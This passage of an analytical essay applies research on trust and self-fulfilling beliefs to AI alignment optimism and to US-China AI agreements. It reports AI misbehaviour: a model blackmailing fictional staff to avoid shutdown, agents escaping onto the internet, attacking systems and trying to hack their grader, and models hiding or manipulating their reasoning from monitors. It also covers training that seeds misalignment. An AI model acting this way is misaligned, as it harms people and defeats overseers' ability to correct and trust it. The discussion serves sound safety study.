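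### Talking and growing slowly

Communication can prevent some of these failures. In 1992 the economist Russell Cooper and three colleagues published an experiment on a two-person stag hunt. Players earned 1,000 points each if both took the risky option, but a player who took it alone earned nothing. The safe option always earned 800. Without communication, almost every pair ended up playing safe. When one player could first announce a non-binding choice, both took the risk in about half of the later rounds, and when both could, they did so about nine times in ten. In a public-goods game a promise is less convincing, since the person making it would earn more by breaking it.

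The economist Roberto Weber found in 2006 that some groups kept choosing high numbers in the lowest-number game when they started as pairs and grew to twelve a few people at a time, whereas groups that began with twelve people did not. Growing slowly helped only when newcomers had seen how the earlier rounds had gone, so they had evidence that the others would cooperate and needed less of the faith that James described.

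### One believer in a group

In a pair, a patient player can lead her partner to choose a higher number. If she keeps choosing 7 while he chooses 5, she loses a little money, but he can see that he would do better by joining her. In a group of fifteen, one person who moves from 1 to 7 while someone else stays at 1 loses 60 cents and doesn't change the group's lowest number. The others see only that number, so they don't learn that she tried, whereas James's passengers would see who stood up.

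Groups therefore need an expectation that most members share, and private faith does not create one. Cooper's players created it by talking, and Weber's newcomers got it by watching the earlier rounds. In the Zurich markets, a single employer could profit from being hopeful because she dealt with one worker at a time and could drop those who let her down.

Governments and companies can talk for months, look up each other's records and inspect each other's work, which should make cooperation easier for them than for the anonymous players in these experiments. But they may lose far more than a few pounds if they misjudge a partner, and they cannot always replace one who cheats. A leader who trusts the other side also has to persuade colleagues who may not. The repayment rates and the 60% threshold therefore cannot serve as estimates of how often states or firms will keep an agreement.

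## Researchers' hope that AI alignment can be solved

AI alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. It is difficult because of how these systems are made. A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict huge amounts of text during pretraining. In post-training, developers reward the behaviour they want. They can watch what the finished model does, but they can't work out its aims from the billions of numbers inside it, and it may behave well in tests but not in other situations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown.

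A researcher who is hopeful about alignment may believe any of four things.

| Belief | What the answer depends on | Can hope affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is solvable in principle | Whether a workable method exists | No |
| Present methods can solve it | How those methods perform on more capable models | No |
| Researchers will solve it in time | Effort, money and the speed of AI development | Yes, through what people do |
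| A given model is aligned now | How that model's training turned out | No, once training is over |

Whether a method exists for aligning machines much smarter than people doesn't depend on anyone's confidence. This is a recording case, like James's stars. So is whether present methods would work on much more capable models. Researchers may improve the methods, but hoping that today's versions are good enough doesn't make them so. A finished model resembles Clifford's ship because its developers' confidence can't make it safer and may lead them to test it less.

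Whether researchers will solve alignment in time is a contribution case. It depends on how many people work on the problem, how well they work, and how soon companies build systems that would be dangerous if misaligned. Hope can affect all three. Suppose the chance that a solution exists is 0.8, and greater effort would raise the chance of finding it in time, if it exists, from 0.3 to 0.6. The overall chance of success would then double from 0.24 to 0.48. But no amount of effort could raise it above 0.8, just as confidence couldn't carry James's climber across a ten-metre gap.

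Magnus's example of Barry Marshall shows how conviction can help even when it has no effect on whether a cure is possible. If Marshall had lost heart after the failed experiments on piglets, doctors might have spent many more years treating ulcers without antibiotics, so his conviction probably brought patients a cure much sooner.

The comparison encourages alignment researchers only up to a point. People remember Marshall because he was right, but other scientists have spent years on wrong ideas and felt just as sure of them, so his conviction is no evidence that a hard problem has a solution. He also chose a test that could have proved him wrong, since he might have stayed well after swallowing the bacteria. He was risking his own stomach, whereas a company that tests a hopeful theory of alignment by building a very powerful system puts other people at risk, as Clifford's shipowner did.

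### Whether hope leads to more work

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks that the risk from AI is "very elastic to how much people try". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If he is right, people's attitudes could matter a great deal, but hope helps only if it makes people try harder.

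Sometimes optimism has the opposite effect. The same article describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Nothing is lost if he is right about the strategies, but if he is wrong, the field has lost a researcher because of optimism. The undergraduates in Vancouver's Mastermind experiments also did worse when they felt more capable.

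Despair can presumably drive people away too, so effort may be greatest when the outcome seems open. Let x be researchers' shared credence that they will solve alignment in time, and suppose, as an invented example, that their chance of doing so is

f(x) = 0.3 + 1.2x(1 − x).

In a hypothetical case, the chance of solving alignment is 0.3 if all researchers despair, 0.6 if their credence in success is 0.5, and 0.3 again if they are all certain of success. The only credence that matches the chance it produces is about 0.59. Encouragement would then improve the chance of success when researchers despair but reduce it when they are already confident. Nobody has measured how researchers' credence actually affects their chance of success, and different people may respond in opposite ways to the same news.

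A single researcher's mood also makes little difference to a worldwide effort, much as one passenger's faith made little difference on James's train. The head of a large company has more influence, because thousands of people may choose their work partly based on what he writes.

Some experts think AI can be made safe but don't assume that it will be. Transformer reports that AI professor Stuart Russell thinks companies could make safe AI but won't do so without regulation. He estimates that they need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks society accepts from nuclear reactors or asteroids. Someone who shares Russell's view has good reason to work for regulation, since they can't assume that things will turn out well without it.

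### What models learn from stories about AI

Hope could also help bring about alignment through the text that models learn from, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive ones. If a model learns from this text that AI systems misbehave, it may misbehave when it has to act as an AI system, because the text has led it to predict that behavior. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

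Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mostly ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the remaining two, they added millions of computer-written articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a temptation. The AI gives in to it in one model's documents and resists it in the other's.

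The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety, and the researchers wrote no documents to match them.

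| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to situations they didn't describe, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect that did not carry over. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, since removing that writing cut misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points.

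All four models then went through the same post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice on 34% of the matched questions, compared with 9% for the one trained on good examples. But the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI now did better than the ordinary-text model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, gloomy writing about AI may do no lasting harm, and might even help.

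Good examples also worked when the researchers added them late. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of pretraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models trained on them throughout. Adding the examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. However, the researchers could do only one training run for each mixture of text, and they tested the models on choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

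Before these results came out, the AI Futures Project had argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes over, and critics had said that such stories might cause what they warned about. In reply, the group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that Claude behaves like the assistant its post-training rewards, not like a robot from a film. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, documents describing Claude as a habitual cheat had made it cheat more, but simple post-training removed most of the effect. The group also thought that one more story would make very little difference. They added that if stories did have this power, it would be good news, because developers could give a model a million stories about AI behaving well.

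Tice and colleagues did something close to that, and the difference persisted after post-training, which counts against the group's main argument. Their results don't count against the argument about a drop in the ocean, because they added billions of tokens of documents. Tice and colleagues also left out the kind of post-training that the AI Futures Project expected to matter most, in which developers reward a model for correct answers to hard problems.

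OpenAI tried that next in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). Tomek Korbak and colleagues took a model similar to the company's o4-mini and trained one copy on about 230,000 of the good documents, another on the same number of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about maths and coding problems. On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still came out in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In most of the realistic chat tests, the good and bad documents had about the same effect, and on one the model trained on bad documents did better. When the models carried out tasks with tools, their average results did not differ significantly. OpenAI used far fewer documents than Tice and colleagues and added them only after pretraining, so more extensive training on them might have worked. For now, the evidence that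 stories about AI shape capable models is weak for both encouraging and frightening stories.

This route doesn't require researchers to be hopeful, because it depends on the model's expectations rather than theirs. A pessimist could fill a training set with cheerful documents, just as someone who privately doubts that a stranger likes him can behave warmly. The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed making fuller use of this by training a model on documents that describe a new alignment technique and report that it worked on that model. If the model then behaves as though the technique had worked, the report becomes true. But reports of failure might become true in the same way. As in the billionaire's offer, the reason to choose the report of success would be that it would be better for that report to be true. Developers would still have to test whether the model had learned to behave as the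 documents described.

### Leike's optimism and Hubinger's doubts

The best-known optimistic case comes from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that alignment increasingly looks solvable. His main evidence is automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third judges the result. By this measure, the Claude models that Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those from May, and OpenAI's and Google's models had also improved. Simple remedies had worked well. After Anthropic added some training examples aimed at behaviour like blackmail, that behaviour fell to almost nothing.

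Models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which could make such results misleading. Leike answers that when his colleagues removed some data that had made one model especially suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved. He infers that awareness of testing explains only a small part of the improvement, though he can't speak for other companies' models.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that researchers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, because they can still read what a model did, see what went wrong and correct it. They lose that check once a model's work is too complicated for people to follow. He uses a scale on which alignment might be about as hard as inventing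 the steam engine, completing the Apollo moon programme, or solving P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science. He thinks the evidence does not rule out the Apollo level.

Hubinger listed three dangers in early 2024. He thought there was a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophically misaligned models, and has since lowered this to 1–5%. He thought there was a 10–15% chance that post-training would accidentally bring out a misaligned character. Researchers have seen this happen, but only with characters that were easy to detect. His greatest worry, at 20–25%, was training models to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business. Money, influence and self-preservation help with almost any such goal, so this training would reward a model for seeking them. A model with its own goals would also have a reason to behave well until training ended. Hubinger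 wrote in November 2025 that developers had barely begun this sort of training, so the lack of observed failures from it was not reassuring.

Leike accepts that nobody yet knows how to align a system much smarter than people. He thinks researchers only need to build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. They could still understand its work, and it could take on the harder problem. In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of measurable failure in small models, including deception and flattery, and their methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. This supports Leike's plan for problems whose solutions people can measure. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge and, by his account, made little progress.

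One reader of Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake, with no independent group to notice it. Hubinger also favours automating the research, but warns that aligning the automated researcher might already require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race between companies might leave the automated researcher too little time.

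Leike and Hubinger disagree less than their titles suggest. Both rely on evidence, and neither argues that people should believe in success because the belief would be useful. They differ over how well success with models that people understand predicts success with models that people don't, and Leike's audits can't settle that. Leike himself writes that being solvable doesn't mean a problem has been solved.

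### Belief in doom

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". A belief can be both in Merton's version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the belief starts out false. If everyone thought disaster was certain, they might stop trying to prevent it, and disaster would follow. It would still not have been inevitable, because they could have acted differently.

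He argues that the belief is false because the usual case for inevitable doom assumes that a trained model will single-mindedly pursue one goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. Hubinger's account of long-term training is a serious reply, because such training might eventually produce more single-minded models. He offers no comparable evidence for the other half of the charge, that belief in doom brings doom about. He also does not think success is assured, and Transformer reports that he puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

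The most prominent pessimists have not given up either. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe themselves as "still being alive and fighting", and ask readers to help spread Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's title is a conditional prediction about superhuman AI, which gives people a reason to stop anyone from building it. Believing the prediction could help prevent the disaster, much as the jeweller's low expectations helped her cut diamonds. It could also discourage talented people from working on alignment, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

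In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's framing narrows the range of actions people will consider and punishes those who speak too plainly. The complaint has some force. Calling a belief self-fulfilling gives people a reason not to voice it, whether or not it is true, so they may keep quiet about real dangers too. A depositor who warns that a bank is insolvent may start a run, but staying quiet won't save the bank if the warning is true.

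Yudkowsky holds that beliefs are only for being true, so he rejects the usefulness of hope as a reason for belief. In a 2022 post about a "Death with Dignity" strategy, he also warned against planning as though a convenient assumption were true because there seems to be no hope otherwise. A researcher who plans this way makes another such assumption the next time she gets stuck. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a 0.3 chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3%. This is a real danger in saying that a plan must work because there is no alternative. The warning doesn't show that alignment will fail, however, and Yudkowsky's forecasts need evidence as much as Leike's do.

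### How the evidence changed during 2026

Leike wrote in early 2026, before the events that Yudkowsky and colleagues recount. AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet that May and began breaking into other companies' systems in July. In January, Amodei had thought Anthropic could realistically train Claude that year to almost never violate the spirit of its written principles. By September, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face had helped convince him that developers needed to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

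The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported in *An Alien Mind* that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the company's previous model. But he believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding its models at full speed for much longer.

Leike's optimism depends on people being able to see what models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of deception. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now solve more problems without writing anything down, and they are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, but OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning, so that training gives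 models no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki hopes to combine reading models' reasoning with monitors that directly access their internal workings, but he expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

These findings make it harder to know what models' aims are, though they don't show that those aims have got worse or that alignment is impossible. This weakens the case for thinking that a given model is aligned now, and it brings closer the situation Hubinger feared, in which researchers can no longer check whether they have succeeded.

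Like Amodei, Pachocki wants companies to slow down. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. The two men's opinions are weaker evidence than a published test, but both have seen results that outsiders have not. Although they think companies are moving too fast, neither has given up on alignment. Pachocki wants to build an automated researcher to help with it, and Amodei wants developers to spend the time gained by slowing down on it.

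### Hope as a reason to build or release

The hardest test for wishful thinking to apply here is the one about the size of the effect. Greenblatt's estimate suggests that effort matters a great deal, but no experiment has measured how much hope adds to effort in this field. Hope may also be unnecessary, since Hubinger is very worried and still works on the problem full-time. Like the smoker with a one-in-eight chance of quitting, a researcher can find the attempt worthwhile at poor odds because so much depends on it. A young scientist choosing a career may need more encouragement, but thinking that her work could make a difference is enough.

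The leading researchers do better at changing their minds in response to evidence. Leike was optimistic in 2022, expressed worry in an internal memo in 2025 and became optimistic again when the audits improved. Hubinger lowered one of his estimates, and Amodei called for a slowdown after the summer's incidents.

None of this makes hope a good basis for releasing a model. Suppose a catastrophic failure would do 99 times as much harm as a successful release would do good. Releasing the model is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe is above 99%. If the evidence puts that chance at 97%, releasing it does, on average, a net harm twice as large as the benefit of a success. An executive whose hope has raised his confidence to 99.5% will release it anyway. That increase of 2.5 points reverses the decision without making the model any safer. Most of the people a failure would harm have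 no say in the decision.

Developers can also wait, like the climber with a rescue party on the way. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. An executive who is already sure his researchers will succeed in time is likely to undervalue that extra time. He needs to compare the options first, using the audits and whatever monitoring can still reveal, and leave the encouragement for the researchers.

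In his November essay, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The promise to stop also depends on the wrong belief, because building AI safely could be possible in principle while the model a company is about to train or release is dangerous. A developer therefore needs to be ready to hold back long before it loses faith in the whole project. Anthropic has apparently done so at least once. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei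 disclosed a delay in training, although he still believes that safe AI is possible.

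## Policymakers' belief that AI agreements will hold

A company that delays training a dangerous model gives its competitors time to catch up, and governments have the same worry about one another. Many people who want AI development to slow down therefore think this will require an agreement, above all between the United States and China. Much like James's train passengers, each government would have good reason to keep to the agreed limits only as long as it expected the other to, and neither can easily see what the other is doing in its data centres.

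If American officials expect China to comply with an AI agreement, they are more likely to recommend that the United States comply too, which gives Chinese officials a better reason to comply. The belief that an agreement will hold could therefore help it hold, and the belief that nobody can stop the AI race could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about this second belief. They distinguished the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race. The description can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes people less willing to cooperate. A real race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to find other ways of describing the technology that would encourage collaboration.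 CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, similarly argued that the real danger for each country was that fear of falling behind would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

The Cold War offers a precedent. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful and that the United States was in the lead. The United States still built about a thousand more, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. This resembles what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy, although the mistaken belief was only one of several causes.

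Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the argument to the United States and China in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and feared that an American effort to win such a race could start one. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe one way this might happen. They cite a comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which present AI as inevitable. Governments that have promised a lot and invested heavily then need results to justify the spending. This is plausible, but a study of documents can't show how much less those governments would have spent if they had described AI differently.

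Others think the rivalry is real whatever anyone calls it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* criticises both AI companies and the idea that technology is beyond human control, but presents the companies as trapped. If their leaders tried to stop, employees would leave for competitors, investors would sue, and China would continue anyway. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the developers, "in their eyes", must continue or lose catastrophically to China. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent considers America's lead its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using.

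These replies are right that the rivalry has causes other than rhetoric. Two countries that distrust each other over Taiwan and trade would still compete over AI even if everyone stopped using the word "race". But a real rivalry doesn't make an unlimited race inevitable. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they agreed to limit their missiles.

### What the two governments announced in 2026

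Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their first summit, in Beijing, produced no signed agreement on AI (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) nevertheless called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

That summit also showed the danger of relying on one government's account. The White House announced that the two presidents agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that they shared the goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

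The two sides first discussed AI in September, during trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The White House version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version says "AI" throughout. The White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

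The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke against global AI regulation, which he thought could hold the technology back. Afterwards he said that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", and no published text shows which is correct. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

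| Reported agreement | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | State Council statement |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | State Council statement |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump's spoken remarks | Xi's own call for human control of AI |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent's television interview | No written statement |

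*Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), the Russian version of the account of the Shenzhen meeting by China's state news agency, Xinhua, attributes its sentence about AI only to Xi. He said that the two countries should coordinate to prevent risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with what Trump and Bessent described, but it isn't a joint promise. Voice of America reported that no written statement from either side mentioned the military agreement. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included this in their published accounts.

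### Which game the governments are playing

The New Republic describes a prisoner's dilemma, though it doesn't use the term. Each player pursues its own interest, and the result is bad for all of them. If that is correct, trusting a rival to show restraint won't help much. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the United States and China are instead in a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They thought that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race to build it is also too dangerous to be worth winning.

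Who is right depends largely on how likely a government is to lose control of what it builds. Suppose, with invented figures, that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each government. A government that races while the other holds back gains 5 if its AI stays under control and loses 20 if it doesn't, and a government whose rival is racing does better by racing too. If the chance of losing control is 2%, racing alone is worth 4.5 on average, so even a government that trusts its rival will want to cheat, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 20%, racing alone is worth nothing on average, so a government that trusts its rival will hold back, and the game is a stag hunt. The change from one game to the other happens at 8%.

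Each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, so evidence that advanced AI is hard to control could do more for an agreement than assurances of goodwill. If their estimates differ, the two governments may also have different incentives to comply. A government that puts the risk at 20% might keep its promise and find that its partner, which puts the risk at 2%, never intended to keep its own.

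Trade disputes and most arms agreements are repeated games, and repetition can leave room for trust even in a prisoner's dilemma. Agreements on superintelligence might be an exception. If the first government to build it gained a permanent advantage, the other would have no later round in which to retaliate.

People also disagree about how much a government would lose by trusting a rival that breaks the agreement. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% whether one government races or both do, and that a disaster would hurt everyone equally. A government that trusts wrongly then faces the same risk of disaster as one that joins the race, and the only extra harm is that it falls behind if no disaster happens. If falling behind means losing one point, the government needs a credence of only about 0.21 that its rival will comply to justify restraint. If it means losing 11 points, because the winner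 could dominate it militarily, the government needs about 0.75. People who expect superintelligence to determine who rules the world therefore have a reason to demand much more evidence that a rival will comply than those who expect it to be mainly a shared danger.

### What a rival can see

A US official's private confidence in China has no effect on Beijing, because Chinese officials see only what the United States says and does. In November, those signals were mixed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Trump praising his relationship with Xi. But three days before their meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding about military AI.

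The chip restrictions don't break any agreement on AI. They make trust less risky for the United States, since a rival with fewer chips would gain less by cheating. But Chinese officials may take the restrictions as a sign that Washington intends to win rather than accept shared limits, which would give them less reason to expect American restraint.

A government that planned to cheat on an agreement would still speak warmly of it, so warm words are weak evidence that it will comply. Conduct is more convincing when a cheating government would want to avoid it. For example, a government that was secretly training a forbidden model would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Inviting them in would give a rival a better reason for trust than any speech, whatever the government's leaders privately believed.

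### Needing less faith

Inspection makes cheating less attractive, because the cheat may get caught before it gains anything, and it gives an honest government a way to show that it is honest. Suppose a forbidden training run takes six months and inspectors have a 30% chance of discovering it in any given month. They then have an 88% chance of discovering it before it finishes. An official who starts with a credence of 0.5 that the rival has no such run under way can reasonably raise it to about 0.89 if inspectors find nothing in six months. This increase in confidence isn't precursive faith, because it is based on evidence, as Clifford thought beliefs should be.

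Inspection could be fragile. By the same calculation, the inspectors' chance of discovering the training run in time falls to 51% if better methods cut the run to two months.

Checking an AI agreement is possible in principle because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, so if one failed, another might still expose a violation. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on external devices that monitor the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that governments could eventually use these methods to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

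Inspectors have to find out what a data centre is doing without learning its owner's secrets. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors could rerun small parts of the process to see whether the declaration matched the record. This would expose a false declaration, but only for chips the inspectors knew about.

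Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, drafted an agreement in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training. The agreement would depend on tracking chips and checking how they are used. Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist. Dangerous research that needs few chips is especially hard to detect, and a stolen or secretly copied model fits on a few hard drives.

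If an AI system built in one country attacks computers in the other, an incident channel lets the first country's government warn the victims quickly and explain that it did not order the attack. This could keep an accident from looking like a deliberate breach. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. But public statements did not specify who would staff the channel announced in September or what would happen after an alert. A government could also stay silent about its own accidents, so a lack of warnings is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

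Governments can also begin with promises that would do them little harm if the other side broke them. They might first exchange results of safety tests, then give notice of very large training runs, and accept limits on those runs only after the earlier steps had gone well. In laboratory experiments, groups that grew slowly sustained cooperation better than groups that started large. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the US-China dialogue on AI should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That might suit an early stage, because each country can test the other's public models, but it would leave out models that companies keep for their own use. Good behaviour in the early stages is also only partial evidence that a government will keep later promises, because it can honour a series of minor promises to gain trust and then break a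 major one.

Companies in the same country have an easier solution, because their government can require all of them to hold back and punish those that don't. They then no longer have to guess what the others will do. Until then, a company can promise to slow down if its competitors do the same and let outsiders check. The company isn't bound if the others refuse, and its promise may reveal that several of them were waiting for someone to go first.

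### Missiles in Europe and a secret programme in Iraq

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. President Reagan often summed up his approach with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors checked the lists, watched crews destroy the missiles, and were stationed permanently outside one missile plant in each country. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The next month they signed START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, which mattered far more to both.

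The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, already wanted to end the arms race, so inspection wasn't the only reason the treaty succeeded. But neither government had to trust the other much at the start, and each could agree to more in 1991 because it had seen what happened after 1987. The trust did not last. Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The inspectors' findings from the 1990s were good evidence about that decade, but not about what Russia was doing twenty years later.

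A party to an agreement can cheat even while inspectors are visiting, as Iraq did. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had gone on in other buildings at a site the agency already visited.

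The earlier inspections had supported the belief that Iraq was following the rules where inspectors looked, and foreign governments had been too reassured by this. In 1997 the agency introduced stronger rules that give inspectors access to more places in countries that accept the rules. AI inspectors would face the same difficulty if a government registered most of its data centres and hid one. They would need to account for the chips that leave the factories as well as those in the registered data centres.

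### Whether an agreement is possible and whether it is being kept

Officials who are sure that China will never accept limits on AI have no reason to propose any, or to pay for the years of engineering that inspection would require. If they are wrong, their pessimism may prevent an agreement that both countries would have kept. The evidence for this pessimism is poor. Rivals have made and verified arms agreements before, and in September the American and Chinese governments published nearly the same wording on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Washington summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

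None of this makes a strong agreement likely. Talking about AI is much easier than limiting it, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes an early deal less likely. But even a modest chance of agreement justifies negotiating, because the downsides of negotiating are very small compared with those of an uncontrolled race.

To believe that a rival is keeping an agreement, officials need definite terms and a way to check them. They can easily check a few terms of the September agreement, such as holding the next round of the dialogue and answering the incident channel. The military understanding has no such terms. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the Shenzhen meeting that neither government had explained how it would work. In the same interview, Bessent applied it to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions".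 A small drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Nobody can yet know whether either country is keeping the understanding, because nobody outside the talks knows what it requires.

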